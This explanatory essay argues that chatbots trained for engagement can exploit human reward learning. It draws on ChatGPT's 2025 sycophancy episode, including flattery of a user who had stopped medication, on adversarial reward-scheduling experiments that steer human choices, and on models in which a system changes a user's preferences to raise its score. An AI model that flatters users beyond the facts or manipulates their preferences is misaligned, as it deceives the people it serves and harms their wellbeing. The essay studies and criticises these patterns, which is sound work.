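# How AI systems trained for engagement can exploit human responses to reward

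## The argument and the ideas it rests on

People tend to repeat actions that have been rewarded, and software companies have long used this tendency to bring customers back. Engagement optimisation means training or selecting a system by how much people use it, measured by how long they stay, how many messages they send and whether they return. Until recently, these systems mostly ranked videos and posts, but they now include chatbots, programs that write replies in ordinary language. Several researchers and technologists worry that a chatbot trained or selected this way could exploit the human response to reward more thoroughly than a slot machine, a social media feed or a human flatterer can.

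A small example of this pattern comes from April 2025, when someone asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea genius and advised investing $30,000 in it, according to the title of a Reddit post that Willison (2025), a software developer, quoted on his blog. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists the exchange with more troubling ones that followed the same update to the model. In one, ChatGPT told a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls that it was proud of them.

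OpenAI's own tests offer better evidence than a single post about whether praise brings a person back the next day. Before the release, the company tried several candidate versions on some of its users, who preferred one version and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees said in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a syndicated New York Times report. That version also had other new features, so praise may not explain all of the extra visits. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) better isolates the effect of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising the user beyond what the facts support. In two of its experiments, participants who talked with a sycophantic model trusted it more, rated its responses higher and said they were more likely to return than those who talked with a non-sycophantic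 one. A stated plan to return is weaker evidence than an actual return, but both findings suggest that sycophancy makes people more likely to come back.

OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout. Sycophancy persisted, including in other companies' chatbots. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people sought personal guidance. The classifier flagged sycophancy in 9 percent of them, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Willison reproduces these figures.

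### Four premises and a conclusion

Written out, the worry is an argument with four premises:

1. Whoever controls the rewards a person receives can steer what that person learns to do.
2. Training a system for engagement or approval tends to produce behaviour that steers people in this way.
3. The hold on the person grows with use.
4. A machine lacks the limits of time, fatigue and cost that restrain human persuaders.

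If all four premises hold, an AI system trained for engagement can exploit people's responses to reward more than older media or human persuaders do. This does not imply that every chatbot does so, or that most users come to harm.

Nothing in the list requires the system to intend anything. Training makes the kinds of replies that score well more common. If flattering replies score well because flattered people come back, flattery becomes more common, and the system doesn't need a goal of hooking anyone or any information about users' weak spots. The company doesn't have to intend this either. Liesl Yearsley, who ran the virtual-agent company Cognea from 2007 to 2014, argued in MIT Technology Review's *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans* that the large technology firms have no bad intentions, but that capital markets may push them toward addictive products.

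*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) defines social reward hacking as an AI system's use of social cues to raise its training signal at the cost of the user's longer-term wellbeing. The paper suggests that this may be most worrying when it is unintended, because people can at least recognise an outside attacker and guard against one. It does not rule out deliberate design, and quotes the head of Replika, a companion app that offers conversation with an AI character as a friend or partner, asking how anyone could fail to fall in love with something that is always there and never criticises.

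Each of the four premises could be false even if the others are true. Praise from a machine might be too weak a reward to change what people do. People might respond to it strongly at first but tire of it within weeks. A developer might train only on whether answers are correct, in which case the human weakness would still exist but nothing would push the system to exploit it. Or a machine's stamina might matter little, because the limit is the listener's own attention and social media feeds are already available all night. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true and the four were independent, the chance that all of them are true would be only about 41 percent (0.8 to the fourth power).

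Part of the argument remains even if the hold on users does not grow and machines have no special advantage over people. The first two premises still describe a product that flatters its users because of how it was trained, which is roughly what OpenAI released in April 2025.

### Reinforcement, engagement and the training signal

Positive reinforcement is a consequence that makes a person more likely to repeat the behaviour it followed. In *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (1957), the psychologist B. F. Skinner measured it as a rise in the rate of responding. For example, a hungry pigeon that receives grain after pecking a disc pecks the disc more often. Because the definition depends only on later behaviour, a chatbot's praise for a business plan, however pleasant, counts as reinforcement only if the person brings the next plan to the chatbot as well. Reinforcement is not necessarily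 harmful, since teachers and parents rely on it daily.

A person may also open an app more and more often without coming to value it more, so a change in behaviour does not establish a change in preference. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) builds operant conditioning, Skinner's term for learning from the consequences of one's actions, into models of how people respond to recommended content. To do so, it has to assume that conditioning alters preferences at all.

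Engagement is the measured use of a product. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), some of whose authors work on large commercial systems, defines it more strictly as a set of behaviours that arise in normal use and that people think correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. But people can engage with things they don't value. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020), Milli, Belli and Hardt point out that a person may reply to a post out of anger, click on it just to find out what it is, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. They still treat engagement as some evidence of value, and an explicit "like" as better evidence than a click.

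OpenAI's public position shows how hard it is to do without engagement measures. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that OpenAI cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It adds that the company does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are also a form of engagement. They are probably a better sign of value than hours are, since people go back to useful tools, though they also go back to slot machines. The figures matter commercially too. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users shortly after making the case for advertising.

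Engineers who train AI systems often use "reward" to mean the number that training increases, while psychologists use it to mean what a person or animal receives. This argument uses the psychologists' sense and calls the engineers' number the training signal. The training signal might be an average rating, the length of a session or a count of return visits. The person's reward is the praise, the relief or the win. When ChatGPT called the stick business genius, the user received praise. If the user had then pressed the thumbs-up icon, OpenAI would have received a data point in favour of replies like that one. The argument is about the loop in which a reward prompts a click, the click feeds the training signal, and training makes the system supply more of the reward.

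### How a chatbot learns from human judgements

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training procedure. Developers start with a base model, which has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing. They train it further on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the developers' scoring system rates them, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely and responses like the lower-rated ones less likely. The score combines several training signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

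Some of the human judgements behind such scores come from paid raters, who usually follow written guidelines. Others come from users, who press thumbs up or thumbs down on answers to their own questions, often while still pleased or annoyed by them. OpenAI added this user feedback as an extra training signal in the April 2025 update, and later judged that it had probably amplified the sycophancy. Suppose 100 people ask about a weak business plan, and 60 would approve of a frank reply but 75 would approve of a flattering one. Training on approval alone would move the system toward flattery, regardless of how the businesses turned out.

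Engagement can also affect which model a company releases after training. OpenAI tests promising candidates on a small number of users before launch and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A company that releases whichever candidate people use most has optimised for engagement, even if it trained the model without usage data.

A recommender feed learns from similar data but can only choose among items that other people have made. It predicts which ones a person will click, share or linger on, and places them near the top. The ranking influences content only through its creators, who have an incentive to cater to the impulses it favours, as *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) describes. A chatbot writes the content itself, for one person, in reply to what that person has just typed,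 so training can alter the wording of the praise directly. The forum post *Cautions about LLMs in Human Cognitive Loops* predicts a similar change for video once models can make clips, and adjust them to a viewer's reactions, faster than anyone can watch. This forecast depends on the cost of generating video continuing to fall.

Chatbots also differ socially from feeds and phones. Kirk and colleagues observe that most people feel no deep bond with the algorithm behind their feed, even when it uses a lot of data about them. People don't befriend a phone they use constantly either, because it only carries messages between people. A chatbot's own messages contain greetings and jokes, developers can give it a stable character, and people respond to it as the source of what they read.

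### From the pigeon box to the chatbot

The psychology behind the argument predates computers. Edward Thorndike's law of effect holds that people repeat behaviour with satisfying consequences and avoid behaviour with unpleasant ones. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024) uses this law as background for a study of upvotes and awards on Reddit. Skinner turned the law into a laboratory method in the 1930s, using a box in which a rat pressed a lever for food. His later work showed that behaviour depends heavily on the schedule of rewards, particularly intermittent reinforcement, where only some instances of a behaviour are rewarded. One pigeon had received grain once every 900 pecks. After the experimenters disconnected the food, it pecked another 73,000 times in four and a half hours.

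In the 1950s, Skinner called the variable-ratio schedule, in which the number of responses needed for a reward varies roughly at random, the heart of all gambling devices, and said that animals will keep responding at a net loss. He did not think the schedule was sinister in itself. B. F. Skinner Foundation's *About Behaviorism, Chapter 4* quotes him crediting it with the persistence of explorers, scientists and composers, which other people attribute to dedication. He may have overstated the schedule's influence. 1cademy's *Skinner's Claim on Pigeons and Pathological Gambling and Its Limitations*, a study aid based on a psychology textbook, mentions later research on rats that suggests the schedule alone does not make a pathological gambler and that brain chemistry plays a part.

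Designers of games and apps took up the same ideas. *Attention is all they need* (2024) discusses intermittent reinforcement together with Eyal's 2014 model of app design, in which the time and effort people have put into a platform become a reason to stay. On social media, much of the reward came from other people, as likes and new followers, and it arrived at unpredictable times.

Chatbots appeared early in this history, mostly as a curiosity. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him build it, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Experiments in the 1990s found that people preferred computers that flattered them. Yearsley's account of Cognea is the first here to describe large-scale commercial use. She wrote that when the company wanted more engagement, it took people from a few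 seconds of interaction to an hour or more a day, but she published no data to support this. *The reward function is already how well you manipulate humans* (Kerry, 2022) argued that novels, art and advertisements already succeed by capturing attention and emotion, and that an AI author could supply endless cliffhangers.

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes conversations with no natural stopping point, in which each validating reply encourages the next message. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI was preparing to retire GPT-4o, the model behind the April 2025 episode, a podcast host interviewing the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that thousands of messages about it were arriving in the programme's chat. Altman said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept". The messages are weak evidence about reward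 in particular, because people can protest at losing a product as much for its usefulness as for any hold it has on them.

Morgan and Ackerman, in *Co-Creative Vulnerability*, give one of the most complete recent accounts of the lineage, from Skinner's box through games and social media to a chatbot's "that's a brilliant idea!" They add that such praise may affect people more than a game's does, because many people think the machine is cleverer than they are. They also write that the model "aims to keep the user interacting", but their argument doesn't require the model to have that aim. The work is a position paper with no new data, and it ends by proposing user studies to test its argument.

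## How people learn from reward and how that learning can be steered

The argument's first premise is that whoever controls a person's rewards can steer what that person learns to do. Psychologists describe this kind of learning with a short equation. Since 2019, several research groups have used such equations, or neural networks that serve the same purpose, to push volunteers toward one of two buttons that carry equal numbers of rewards. Pressing a button for a cent is very different from talking to a chatbot, but these experiments are among the most direct tests of the premise so far.

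### The delta rule

The equation, which psychologists call the delta rule, describes how a person revises the value they expect from an action each time they try it:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward the person received and the reward they expected. The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single outcome moves the expectation. If someone starts out expecting nothing, has a learning rate of 0.2 and receives a reward of 1 three times in a row, the first reward raises the expectation from 0 to 0.2. The second produces an error of 0.8, and adding a fifth of that error brings the expectation to 0.36. The third produces an error of 0.64 and brings the expectation to 0.488. Although the rewards are equal, each one raises the expectation by less than the one before.

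After ten rewards the value is 0.89, and after twenty it is 0.99, so the next reward produces a prediction error of only about 0.01. The person learns almost nothing from that reward. They stay interested in the action because its value is now near its maximum, so a fully predictable reward can still maintain behaviour.

Under intermittent reinforcement, each try turns out better or worse than the person expected, even after they have learned how often the reward comes. If a reward of 1 follows one try in four, at random, the learned value hovers around 0.25. A win then produces a prediction error of about +0.75 and a miss an error of about −0.25. Three misses cancel one win, so the value has no overall trend.

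Researchers use the same rule to model real choices. For example, *Dissociable roles of left and right temporoparietal junction in strategic competitive interaction* applies it to people playing a competitive game. The rule is an approximation, and in *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025) argue that linear updates like this one may oversimplify how people respond to rewards. The rule also describes only what a person expects and therefore tends to choose, which can differ from what they enjoy.

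### Why intermittently rewarded behaviour is slow to die out

When a behaviour is no longer rewarded, people and animals eventually stop doing it, which psychologists call extinction. They take longer to stop if the behaviour used to be rewarded only some of the time. Researchers have studied this partial reinforcement extinction effect since the 1940s.

The delta rule alone predicts the opposite. If people simply acted on the values it produces, someone used to intermittent rewards would quit before someone used to a reward every time. Each unrewarded try multiplies the value by 0.8. For the person who was rewarded every time, the value starts at 1 and takes eleven misses to fall below 0.1. For the person who was rewarded one time in four, it starts at 0.25 and takes five misses to fall below 0.1.

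A better explanation is that people rewarded intermittently take longer to notice that anything has changed. A single miss is a clear sign of change to someone who was rewarded on every try, but if one try in four was rewarded at random, ten misses in a row still happen by chance about 6 percent of the time. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* describes a simulation by Redish and colleagues in which a learning program tracked the time since its last reward and used it to judge whether conditions had changed. The program also took longer to stop responding after intermittent reward.

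*Affective–associative two-process theory* reviews a related account, which measures persistence by the number of expected rewards that fail to arrive. Skinner's pigeon pecked 73,000 times without reward, but at its old rate of one grain per 900 pecks, it had missed only about 81 grains. A pigeon used to a grain for every peck would miss that many in 81 pecks. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* mentions two older explanations: frustration theory, in which the animal learns to keep responding while it anticipates frustration, and sequential theory, in which it learns that a run of misses tends to end in a reward.

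Evidence that partial reinforcement makes people more persistent is limited, despite the popularity of the slot-machine comparison. Researchers have tested the effect mainly in animals, according to *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD*. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others*, which studies persistence at a slot-machine game, cites work in which frequent gamblers kept responding longer than recreational gamblers after rewards ended. The cited work also described the evidence on partial reinforcement in gambling as sparse. The frequent gamblers may have been more persistent before they started gambling.

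### Is a chatbot like a slot machine?

Shen and Yoon compared chatbots to slot machines in *The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces* (2025), which examined the interfaces of eight popular chatbots. According to Iyer's summary of their reasoning in *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* (2025), users can't predict which replies will please them, and uncertainty about reward tends to increase the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, as it does in slot-machine play. Five of the eight chatbots also displayed their replies word by word, which Shen and Yoon likened to the graphics that signal a possible win. Examining an interface can identify features that might have this effect, but not how users respond to them.

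The comparison with slot machines fits praise badly, because a slot machine pays out rarely and a flattering chatbot praises almost everything. Compton and Nagendran (2026), in *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent*, call this noncontingent approval, meaning approval that stays much the same whether the user has behaved well or badly. In their example, a user tells a chatbot "You didn't do a good job on that". A colleague would probably ask what went wrong, but the chatbot apologises and thanks the user, who learns nothing about giving useful criticism.

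But this approval does depend on the user sending a message. If someone shows a chatbot a good plan on Monday and a bad one on Tuesday, and it calls both brilliant, the praise gives them no reason to write better plans, but it has rewarded them twice for opening the chatbot. Praise is therefore close to continuous reinforcement for opening it. The speed of the replies adds to this effect. In CP24's *It's just been my best friend* (2026), Shen contrasted chatbots with social media, where nobody is guaranteed an instant response from other people.

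Under continuous reinforcement, where every response is rewarded, people learn a behavior quickly and stop quickly once the rewards end. If constant praise were a flattering chatbot's only attraction, people should take it up quickly and drop it quickly if the company removed the flattery. If the slot-machine comparison is right, they would keep coming back for a long time after that.

A real conversation probably mixes the two. Suppose praise is worth 0.3 and comes with every reply, and one reply in four also solves the user's problem, worth another 0.7. The user comes to expect about 0.475 per message. A reply that solves the problem produces an error of +0.525, and one that only flatters produces an error of −0.175. These errors arise because the user can't predict which replies will add a useful answer to the constant praise. On this account, much of the slot-machine-like unpredictability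 comes from the chatbot's uneven usefulness, which a company would have to reduce anyway to make a better product.

How closely chatbots match either pattern depends on how often they praise people, but Compton and Nagendran give no measured rate. The 9 percent figure from Anthropic's classifier doesn't provide that rate either, because it covers only sycophancy and excludes earned praise, which is just as rewarding.

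### An adversary with a budget of rewards

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, proposed a task in which a designer uses rewards to steer a participant's choices. The participant chooses between two buttons 100 times and learns after each choice whether it earned a reward, but never whether the other button would have earned one. The designer tries to make the participant choose one button, the target, as often as possible. This would be trivial if the designer could reward the target every time and the other button never, but the designer must assign exactly 25 rewards to each button and can decide only which trials they fall on.

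Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a program to do this. They first used records of 484 people doing the task under ordinary reward schedules to train a recurrent neural network to predict a person's next choice. This network, which keeps a running summary of past choices and rewards, served as a model of a human participant.

Dezfouli and colleagues then trained another program, the adversary, to assign the rewards. They trained it against the model of a participant because training takes far more rounds than human volunteers could provide. The adversary's training signal increased whenever the model chose the target. They then tested the adversary on 157 new people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace. As each person made choices, the network updated its summary of them, and the adversary used that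 summary to place the next rewards.

These people chose the target 70 percent of the time. With equal numbers of rewards, one might expect 50 percent, so the adversary gained about 20 extra choices in every 100. The adversary did better in simulation, at 76.4 percent, perhaps because the new participants differed from the people whose choices had trained the model.

The tactic relies on participants seeing only the rewards they collect. The adversary assigned rewards to the target button when the person was likely to choose it, and to the other button when the person was unlikely to choose that one. In one simulated run, the adversary began with a series of target rewards. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, it assigned the other button's rewards when they would go unseen and rewarded the target only occasionally, saving the rest for later. If the person strayed to the other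 button, the adversary briefly increased the target's rewards to bring them back.

The delta rule shows why so few rewards are enough. In the earlier example, the person's value for the target reached 0.488 after three rewards. Two unrewarded choices lower it to 0.31, and one more reward raises it to 0.45. Meanwhile, the adversary has assigned four rewards to the other button, all on trials when the person was pressing the target. Both buttons have now had four rewards, and nobody has lied to the person about any outcome, but their value for the other button is still zero.

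In another run, the simulated person tended to return to the target button after an unrewarded try at the other one, a habit the network had learned from human data. The adversary exploited this habit by placing rewards on the other button immediately after each such try, when the person was least likely to find them.

Such habits strongly affect how well an adversary can steer choices. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard model that uses the delta rule to value each option. It got simulated Q-learners to choose the target 73.4 percent of the time, but got the model of human choice to do so only 58.1 percent of the time. The adversary trained on human data got Q-learners to choose the target only 55.2 percent of the time. People do learn from prediction errors, but a designer who knows only the delta rule has much less power over them than one with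 records of their choices.

Dezfouli and colleagues ran two more experiments. In one, participants had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols and received no information about the individual participant. It raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 over 350 trials. This result concerns attention and provides little evidence about how people respond to reward.

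The other experiment, which is closer to a relationship, lasted ten rounds. In each round, a participant received 20 units of money and could invest any amount of it with a trustee. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the trustee chose how much to return. An adversary playing the trustee, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and repaid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Dezfouli and colleagues then trained a different adversary to equalize the two players' earnings, and the gap between them shrank. The same method can therefore work for or against the participant, depending on the goal the designer chooses.

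### The choice-engineering competition

Dan and Loewenstein had proposed their task as a public competition between two ways of influencing people, choice architecture and choice engineering. Choice architecture uses rules of thumb from psychology, such as putting the target option's rewards early because first impressions last. Choice engineering uses a mathematical model of the chooser to search for the best reward schedule among roughly 6 × 10^46 possibilities. In their simulations, Q-learners chose the target 55 percent of the time under the early-rewards rule and 64 percent under a schedule engineered for Q-learning. A schedule engineered for the wrong model did worse than the rule of thumb, at 53 percent.

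Competitors could enter a static schedule, fixed in advance, or a dynamic one that responded to each participant's choices. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein reported the results in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) and concluded that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the most effective schedule was based on a model called CATIE, which combines several human tendencies, including inertia and sensitivity to trends. That schedule, which Plonsky had designed with a colleague, significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or intuition.

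Oren Amsalem and a colleague also claim the best score in the competition, which tested 3,521 people. *Behind RaCaS* reports that their dynamic program, RaCaS, scored 69.8 percent, higher than every other static or dynamic entry. Their static schedule scored about 64 percent, not significantly different from the winner of the static track. The university's announcement doesn't mention separate tracks, but the two claims are compatible if CATIE won the static track and RaCaS the dynamic one. In that case, the evidence for models over intuition is stronger for fixed schedules than for adaptive ones, because RaCaS was developed from a psychological intuition.

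The hunch came from colleagues who tried early versions and kept saying they had figured out the logic. RaCaS gave people a pattern to find by spacing the target's rewards at regular intervals, which grew longer as the person stuck with the target. If the person switched, it disrupted the pattern for a while. The pair think that the feeling of understanding the pattern was itself rewarding, though they say further work is needed to separate this from ordinary reinforcement. Their result is still evidence against the idea that rewards must be unpredictable to keep people engaged. The same preference for regularity may keep users engaged with a chatbot that reliably responds as they have come to expect.

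RaCaS and the adversary built by Dezfouli and colleagues used quite different methods but reached almost the same score, about 70 percent. The two teams tested different people, so the match may be a coincidence, but the effect is now less likely to be the result of a single lucky sample.

### Who resists

An average of 70 percent can hide large differences between people. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues classified 36 percent of subjects as resistant to this kind of steering and reported that they could predict a person's susceptibility before the steering began. The International Conference on Machine Learning lists the abstract on its website without stating whether the main conference or a workshop accepted the work. The study's two tasks match the button and key-pressing tasks that Dezfouli and colleagues used, and the abstract doesn't identify the source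 of the data, so the analysis may not be independent evidence that steering works.

George and colleagues fitted very small neural networks to people's choices and looked for fixed points, where a person's preference would settle if undisturbed. Under an adversary, the fixed point for unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 to +1.11. If these figures are log-odds of choosing the target, as the units in the abstract suggest, then even without reward the person would drift toward choosing it about 75 percent of the time, up from 44 percent. This would mean the adversary had changed a standing preference as well as individual choices.

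The prediction of susceptibility rests on a correlation of −0.60 between a person's initial fixed point and their susceptibility. Part of this correlation may be arithmetic. If susceptibility means how far a person moved, and the adversary brings most people to about the same place, those who started furthest away will have moved furthest. The reported slope of −0.86 is close to the −1 that this would produce. Resistant people were nearly indifferent between the options at the start, so they may have had less far to move. A stronger test would measure new people first, predict how each would respond, and only then expose them to the adversary.

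### From two buttons to everyday life

All of these button experiments are short, and participants have little at stake. In the main experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues, participants received 40 cents plus one cent for each reward, and could earn at most 50 cents extra. People may follow whichever button paid last because working out a better strategy isn't worth the effort. They might think more carefully about decisions that affect their savings or their marriage.

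The experimenter also controls more in the button task than a chatbot does in conversation. Participants knew nothing about either button except the rewards it had given. Someone with a bad business plan can ask a friend, look at what similar products sell for, or try to find a customer, and any of these could outweigh the chatbot's praise. Participants had no reason to prefer either button, so the results don't show that rewards could pull people toward something they would otherwise reject. On the other hand, the 25-reward rule made the adversary's job harder than a flattering chatbot's, because a chatbot doesn't have to praise every option equally.

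The best evidence that such learning operates outside the laboratory and over longer periods comes from social media. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums. In its model, people learn the average rate at which they receive likes and post sooner when that rate is high. On Instagram, people waited about 18 percent less time between posts, a reduction of roughly eight hours, when their estimated reward rate was high rather than low. On the forums, the reductions ranged from 8 to 18 percent.

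These records can't rule out other causes, such as a holiday that might produce both better photographs and more frequent posts. So Lindström and colleagues ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes and received likes that seemed to come from other participants. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited 10.9 percent longer between posts when likes were scarce. The social reward changed their behaviour, but the effect was modest given that the average number of likes differed by a factor of about three.

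Some people hardly responded to likes. On Instagram, a model without learning fit the behavior of about 30 percent of users better than a model with learning. This is close to the 36 percent whom George and colleagues called resistant, but the two studies measured different things, and nobody has shown that the same people would resist both likes and buttons. In the meme experiment, people with more Instagram followers responded less to likes, perhaps because they had grown used to them. If praise works the same way, a heavy user of a flattering chatbot might come to respond less to each compliment.

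None of these experiments used a chatbot's words as the reward. Lindström and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which likes and other social rewards engaged much the same mechanisms as money and other non-social rewards, so people probably learn from another person's praise in a similar way. It is less certain that they learn this way from a machine's praise, because they may discount it. Researchers could test this by adapting the button task so that two equally capable chatbots give the same number of compliments with different timing, then counting how often people return to each.

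## Why a system that maximises engagement tends to find these weaknesses

The adversary in the button experiments steered people because Dezfouli and colleagues built it to do so. A company that trains a feed or a chatbot for engagement only wants people to use it more, but the argument's second premise is that this training tends to produce steering anyway. Most of the case for this premise is theoretical, consisting of a few proofs about idealised users and several simulations in which the users are also programs.

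### The optimisation problem

Suppose a system deals with one person over n steps. At each step the person is in some state s, which covers their mood, beliefs, tastes and habits, and the system produces an output a, such as a video or a reply. The output brings in some engagement, e, and it also moves the person into a new state, which affects how they respond to the next output. Training searches for the way of choosing outputs that makes this total as large as possible on average:

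e(s₁, a₁) + e(s₂, a₂) + … + e(sₙ, aₙ)

The number of steps, n, is the horizon. With a horizon of 1, training counts only the response to the current output. With a long horizon, it might also count weeks of later visits. The total doesn't include the person's benefit or any view about which states are good for them. An output that raises the total by moving someone into a different state therefore counts as much as one that raises it equally by giving a better answer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse a general version of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning are an example, because such systems generally count each click when the person makes it, whatever state the person is in by then.

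A system trained to maximise engagement can exploit people in three ways. First, engagement may be a poor measure of benefit, which is a problem even if the person never changes. Second, a system that optimises for the short term may choose what pleases the person now and ignore later harm. Third, a system that optimises for the long term may earn more reward by changing the person so that they engage more.

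### Two selves and one usage log

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare a platform to a party host. A guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host concludes that the guest wants a refill. The host may be right, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. With probability p, which they call "moreishness", an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the person moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Items are worth v on average to the reflective self until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. For each item, the person also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been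 doing. The model treats the reflective self's benefit as the person's benefit.

A visit then has two phases. The person wants to be there for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, the impulsive self keeps them there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives:

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

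Moreish content, which is hard to stop consuming, makes visits longer but less beneficial to the user. A company that observes only the length of visits can't tell whether people stay because they want to or because they can't stop.

An invented example shows how far use and benefit can diverge. Suppose the items are messages to a chatbot, with W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.5. One version of the chatbot answers the question and stops, so p = 0. A second version ends every reply with a compliment and a tempting follow-up question, which raises p to 0.75. People send 2 messages per visit to the first version and 5 to the second, but their benefit falls from 4 to 1. A company that releases whichever version people use more will release the second.

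| Moreishness (p) | Messages per visit | Benefit, if messages are always worth 3 | Benefit, if messages are worth 3 + 2p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 11, if the person came at all | −5, so the person stays away | −1.4, so the person stays away |

In the third column, benefit reaches zero at p = 0.8. Above that, the reflective self would refuse to open the chatbot. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if a company can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises use always leaves the person with no benefit. In the company's data, use climbs steadily until the person quits "cold turkey".

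In the last column, whatever makes the replies tempting also makes them better, as a warm tone might. Benefit now rises until p = 0.5 and then falls, while messages per visit keep rising until p is about 0.88. An increase in engagement can therefore accompany either a rise or a fall in benefit, depending on p.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove two results about when maximising engagement fails to benefit people most. First, if the option people use most isn't the one that benefits them most, the most-used option must either be more moreish or hold their interest for longer while giving them less per item. They illustrate the latter with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. A chatbot that spreads an answer over six messages would be another example. Second, if nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has roughly the same value, maximising engagement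 gives people nearly the greatest benefit available.

The model's assumptions about companies and users are generous. The company is assumed to want only to benefit its users and to go wrong by trusting usage data. The user's reflective self decides whether to open the product and correctly predicts what an average visit will be like, so in the long run a product may give users no net benefit but can't leave them worse off than if they had stayed away. That protection fails if people open the product on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues mention content that friends share through other apps, which reaches people before the reflective self can refuse. Siding with the reflective self is also debatable, because someone may be glad of an hour's conversation they hadn't planned.

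### Pleasing people now

The users in that model never change. If they can, a short horizon creates another problem, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with clickbait. A misleading headline gets more clicks today but makes the reader trust the source less. In a made-up example, an honest headline gets 2 clicks every day, while clickbait gets 3 on the first day and only 1 a day afterwards, because the reader has become distrustful. Over ten days, the honest approach gets 20 clicks and clickbait gets 12. A system with a one-day horizon still picks clickbait, because it gets more clicks on the first day.

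Training on thumbs-up ratings of single replies has the same short horizon, because users rate a reply before they find out how acting on it turns out. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that when raters compare a language model's answers, training without special precautions can favour flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of information, if these get the rater to choose the answer. All of this can happen without the model planning anything, so it is the simplest explanation of ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025.

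### Changing the user

Over a long horizon, clickbait no longer raises a system's score, but other tactics start to. Carroll and colleagues imagine a man called Bob and a system that can show him conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first, so showing him the first one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one at +100. Over two steps, the gain only cancels the loss. From three steps on, the highest-scoring policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted, even though he initially wanted the system never to do this.

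They also prove a theorem about a simple class of such cases. The person has two ways of judging what the system does, a single action switches them from one to the other, and they can't switch back. If the system can earn a higher average score after the switch than it could without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy makes the switch. This is because the system loses points only once, when it switches the person, while the gain keeps accumulating. If a switch loses 100 points and then adds 1 point a day, the gain makes up for the loss after 100 days.

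The scores in this theorem are the person's own judgements at each moment, and Bob really is satisfied once converted, so honest feedback does not remove the incentive. But the theorem describes the best possible policy, which actual training may never find.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, investigated when a learning system will act on such an incentive. In one test, a program that cooperated lost half a point immediately and gained a full point at the next step. They set the program up to maximise only its score at the current step, so it should never have cooperated, and under ordinary training it almost never did. They then added an outer loop, which trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although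 the researchers hadn't changed how they were scored. Copies that happened to cooperate had higher scores by the time they were compared, so the outer loop kept them.

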